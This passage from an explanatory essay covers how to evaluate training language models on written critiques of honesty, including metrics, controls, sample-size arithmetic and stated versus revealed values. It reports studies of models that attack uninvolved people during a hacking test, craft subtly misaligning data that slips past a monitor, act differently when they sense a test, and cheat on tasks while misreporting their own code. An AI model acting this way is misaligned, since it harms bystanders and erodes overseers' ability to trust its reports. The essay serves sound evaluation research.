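Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. If a model closes 80 per cent of the gap on messages to relatives, 60 per cent on job references and none on progress reports, the ordinary average is 47 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. The geometric mean better reflects whether the model learned honesty in general.

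The researchers also used the unseen test to choose which methods to examine further, so their final check was a separate audit with open-ended conversations of up to five turns. Similarly, developers who choose the best of ten policies by the job references they write need new requests to judge the one they chose.

The second test can include the villain's false alibi and the surprise party if the critic has said beforehand that she would accept them. The most revealing cases are pairs that differ by one fact. In one version of the request, the woman has savings but doesn't want to lend them. In the other, a repair bill really has emptied her account. The figures below are invented.

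| Policy | Mentions a repair bill when it is real | Mentions one when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% |
| Learned to avoid repair bills | 4% | 2% |
| Learned not to invent excuses | 78% | 3% |

A test with only requests where the bill is not real would rank the policy that avoids repair bills slightly above the honest policy.

For the third test, suppose the policy passes 90 per cent of requests in each of five wordings. If it fails the same requests every time, 90 per cent of requests pass in all five wordings. If the failures are scattered at random, only $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, do. The average is 90 per cent in both cases, so developers should also report how many requests pass in every wording. Translated requests need native speakers to check the translation and judge the answer, because a refusal that sounds plain in one language may sound rude in another. People's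 moral judgments can also shift with the language they use, as they did in the footbridge experiment, so an answer in Polish should meet the standards of Polish speakers and need not match the English one.

In the last test, the critic sees messages from the trained model, the original model and any control models, in random order and without labels. She should judge each message before explaining her judgment, because explaining can change it. She should also judge the messages themselves, not a description of the trained model's values, which she might approve because it flatters her. If she dislikes a message that follows her critique exactly, either the model learned something other than what she meant or she misstated what bothered her, and her comment on the new message may show which.

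Developers can also include people like the brother, even though he had no say in the training. His opinion is relevant to whether the critic's value was a good one to teach, but it can't show whether the model learned that value.

### Controls

A policy can pass all four tests for reasons unrelated to the critiques. To check whether the critiques were responsible, developers can train more copies of the original model on the same requests and change only the feedback.

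| Control | What replaces the remark about the lie | What it suggests if it does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | "Improve this message" | The model could already write honest messages |
| Shuffled critique | A remark about some other message | The content of the critique made no difference |
| Verdict without reasons | "This message is not acceptable" | Knowing that something was wrong was enough |
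| Comparison feedback | As many choices between drafts as the critic could make in the same time | The critiques were not worth the extra effort per answer |

The experiments on ILF and on text feedback included some of these controls, but for summaries, programs, puzzles and mathematics.

When critiques concern a value, a shuffled remark can fit its new message by accident. If half of all the remarks complain about lies, this will happen often, and the shuffled control will do well even if the model makes close use of what the critiques say. Developers can avoid this by also shuffling in remarks from unrelated tasks. A shuffled remark can also do harm, because a refining model may follow bad advice. Real critiques could then beat the shuffled control without improving anything, so developers also need the control with no critique. In self-distillation the shuffled control should do almost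 no harm, since Kleine Buening and colleagues found that irrelevant messages hardly changed the model's probabilities.

Matching the human time makes a big difference to the last control. Annotators working at the speeds of Scheurer's would take about 51 hours to write 1,000 critiques, and could make about 2,950 comparisons in the same time. Developers should also train each copy several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance.

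### How many judgments to collect

Suppose critics choose between a message from the trained policy and one from a control. If the critiques made no difference, the policy would win 50 per cent of the time. To detect a true win rate of 55 per cent, developers need about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha \sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)} + z_\beta \sqrt{p_1(1 - p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

judgments, where $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.55$. Setting $z_\alpha = 1.96$ limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Then

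$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times 0.4975}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 783$$

At 62 seconds each, the judgments would take about 13 and a half hours. With only 100 judgments, the standard error would be 5 points, so a result of 55 per cent would be quite likely even if the critiques had no effect.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but one critic's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each critic judges $m$ pairs and her judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of judgments is $1 + (m - 1)\rho$ times as large. For ten pairs and a correlation of 0.1, which is a guess, this factor is 1.9, and the total rises to 1,488 judgments, or 149 critics.

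Comparing the two policies directly takes fewer judgments. If critics instead compared each policy with human-written messages, distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate from a 50 per cent one would take about 1,565 judgments per policy, or 3,130 in total, even before allowing for correlation.

### What a model says it values

Asking a model whether it would lie to spare someone's feelings gives only weak evidence of what it would do, though it is much easier than observing its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. Training on critiques may widen the gap between the two, because a model that has practised writing about honesty has practised exactly what the question tests.

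*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten models and 47 people on a standard questionnaire about values and on decisions in particular scenarios. The models' declared values matched the values in their decisions only weakly, and the same was true of the people. A questionnaire would therefore be a poor guide to the critics' values as well as the models'. On average, the models' decisions correlated with the people's at 0.99, so a model can evidently describe its values poorly and still make quite ordinary choices.

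Asking the model to think before it acts doesn't solve the problem. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models state their values, reason about a situation and write dialogue for it, across 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue consistently departed from the models' stated values even when they reasoned explicitly. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. In the brother example, this favours grading only the message, not a thoughtful paragraph about honesty before it.

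The form of the test also affects the result. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gives a model the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out in a software environment. The model's apparent values differ greatly between the two. *Mind the Gap* (2026) links the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences to how researchers ask. If the model will eventually send messages from the woman's account, developers should test it in a setting where it can send messages from an account.

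While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

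Conversations with real users are better evidence. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used a model to identify the values that Claude showed in 308,210 conversations from one week of February 2025. "Transparency" appeared in 17.4 per cent of them, and the values varied a great deal with the task. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all the labels they checked. But the labels describe only what is visible in the conversation, and a warm message about a repair bill looks the same whether or not the bill exists. Claude also strongly resisted the user in only 3 per cent of conversations, and those were the ones where it tended to state its ethical values openly. A survey of ordinary use may therefore contain few cases in which honesty had a downside.

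### What the training text can hide

Developers might hope to skip some of this testing by reading the training data, because if the refinements are all honest and kind, it seems the model can learn only good things from them.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. The researchers gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls, even after the researchers filtered out any reference to the trait. The same happened with some harmful traits. The researchers did not see the effect when the two models came from different base models.

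That last condition is a concern for training on critiques because the refining model is often a copy of the policy or a closely related model. If the refining model tends to flatter people, the policy could pick up the habit even from messages to the brother that contain no flattery. The same refining model also writes the training messages for the control with no critique, so if the control flatters people too, the critiques are probably not the cause.

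Deliberately harmful data can also look innocent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce examples that would misalign a small experimental model without alerting a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The setup favoured Claude, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, so we can't infer much from the result about how often such data would arise by accident. But it shows that passing a screen doesn't prove a dataset is safe, particularly when a model wrote the data and could learn from the screen's results. Developers therefore have to test the trained model for more than the value they meant to teach.

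### Models that recognize a test

A weakness of testing behaviour is that the model may behave differently because it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

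In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) stresses that a model may wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.2 scored high for test awareness in 43 per cent of transcripts, and the scoring guide implies that in those cases the awareness shaped something the model did. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's report about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

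Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially if the information was right and lowered it if the information was wrong.

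*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that seems to contradict the second finding. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The two findings may be compatible, because a line about measuring behaviour hints at the purpose of the test. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. It also suggests that grading by eye is risky, because Fable's accounts of its solutions misstated numbers in its own code but were so convincing that peralice at first took the grader's reports of cheating for bugs.

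Developers can test this by giving the policy the request about the brother in its plain form, then with a note that someone will check the message for honesty, and then with a note that someone will check it for warmth. If the model leaves out the repair bill only when given the honesty note, it can recognize what honesty requires but does not apply it by default. If neither note changes the message, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have already inferred the purpose of the plain request.

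A better remedy is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes removing identifying details from past conversations and replaying them with the new model. Requests for help refusing a relative are presumably common enough in a large service to provide a decent sample. But the logs won't always show whether an excuse was true, so developers would still need some cases whose facts they control.

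### How far model critics can stand in for people

Most of the training experiments from 2025 and 2026 used models as critics, but they are still reasonable evidence about how training on critiques works. If a policy improves more with relevant critiques than with shuffled ones, then it can learn behaviour from the content of a critique, and there is no obvious reason this would change when a person writes the critique.

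The amount of feedback needed is less likely to carry over from model critics to human ones. When Claude Opus 4.1 repeatedly graded the same story for Ye and Benton, its scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points out of 100. If a human critic's scores had a standard deviation of 15, it would take the average of nine of them to match the precision of one score with a standard deviation of 5, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Model critics also comment on every answer, often with access to the correct solution, and they write in a style that is probably easy for other models to interpret, while a person may leave a comment as brief as "bit much".

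These experiments provide the least evidence about whether the policy learned what people value. In Ye and Benton's study, Opus stood in for the expert and also supplied the final scores. This was a sensible way to measure how well a grader can imitate an expert, but even complete success would show only that the stories suited Opus. Kleine Buening and colleagues' test of adaptation to personal taste has the same limit, because a model both played the user and judged the results.

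Researchers could learn more from a study with human critics if the critics disagreed with one another. They might recruit 75 people who accept white lies within a family and 75 who don't. Each person would criticize 20 messages, which takes about an hour, and the researchers would train one policy on each group's critiques. On new requests, each person would then choose ten times between a message from their own group's policy and one from the other group's, without knowing which was which. That gives 1,500 judgments, just over the 1,488 needed to detect a 55 per cent win rate under the earlier assumptions.

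If one policy simply wrote better messages, both groups would tend to prefer it, and the average win rate for people's own policy would stay near 50 per cent. A clearly higher rate would mean the critiques had taught the policies something on which the groups differ. Some requests should involve neither relatives nor money, to test whether the difference extends beyond the messages people criticized.

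The researchers could train two more policies for each group, one on comparisons that took the group as long to make as its critiques took to write, and the other on critiques from a model that had read a few of the group's own and written the rest. If people liked the policy trained on the model's critiques as much as the one trained on their own, developers could use model critics for this value with some confidence. If they clearly preferred the policy trained on their own critiques, people would be supplying something that was absent from the experiments with model critics. Having them judge the policies again a month later would show whether they still felt the same way.
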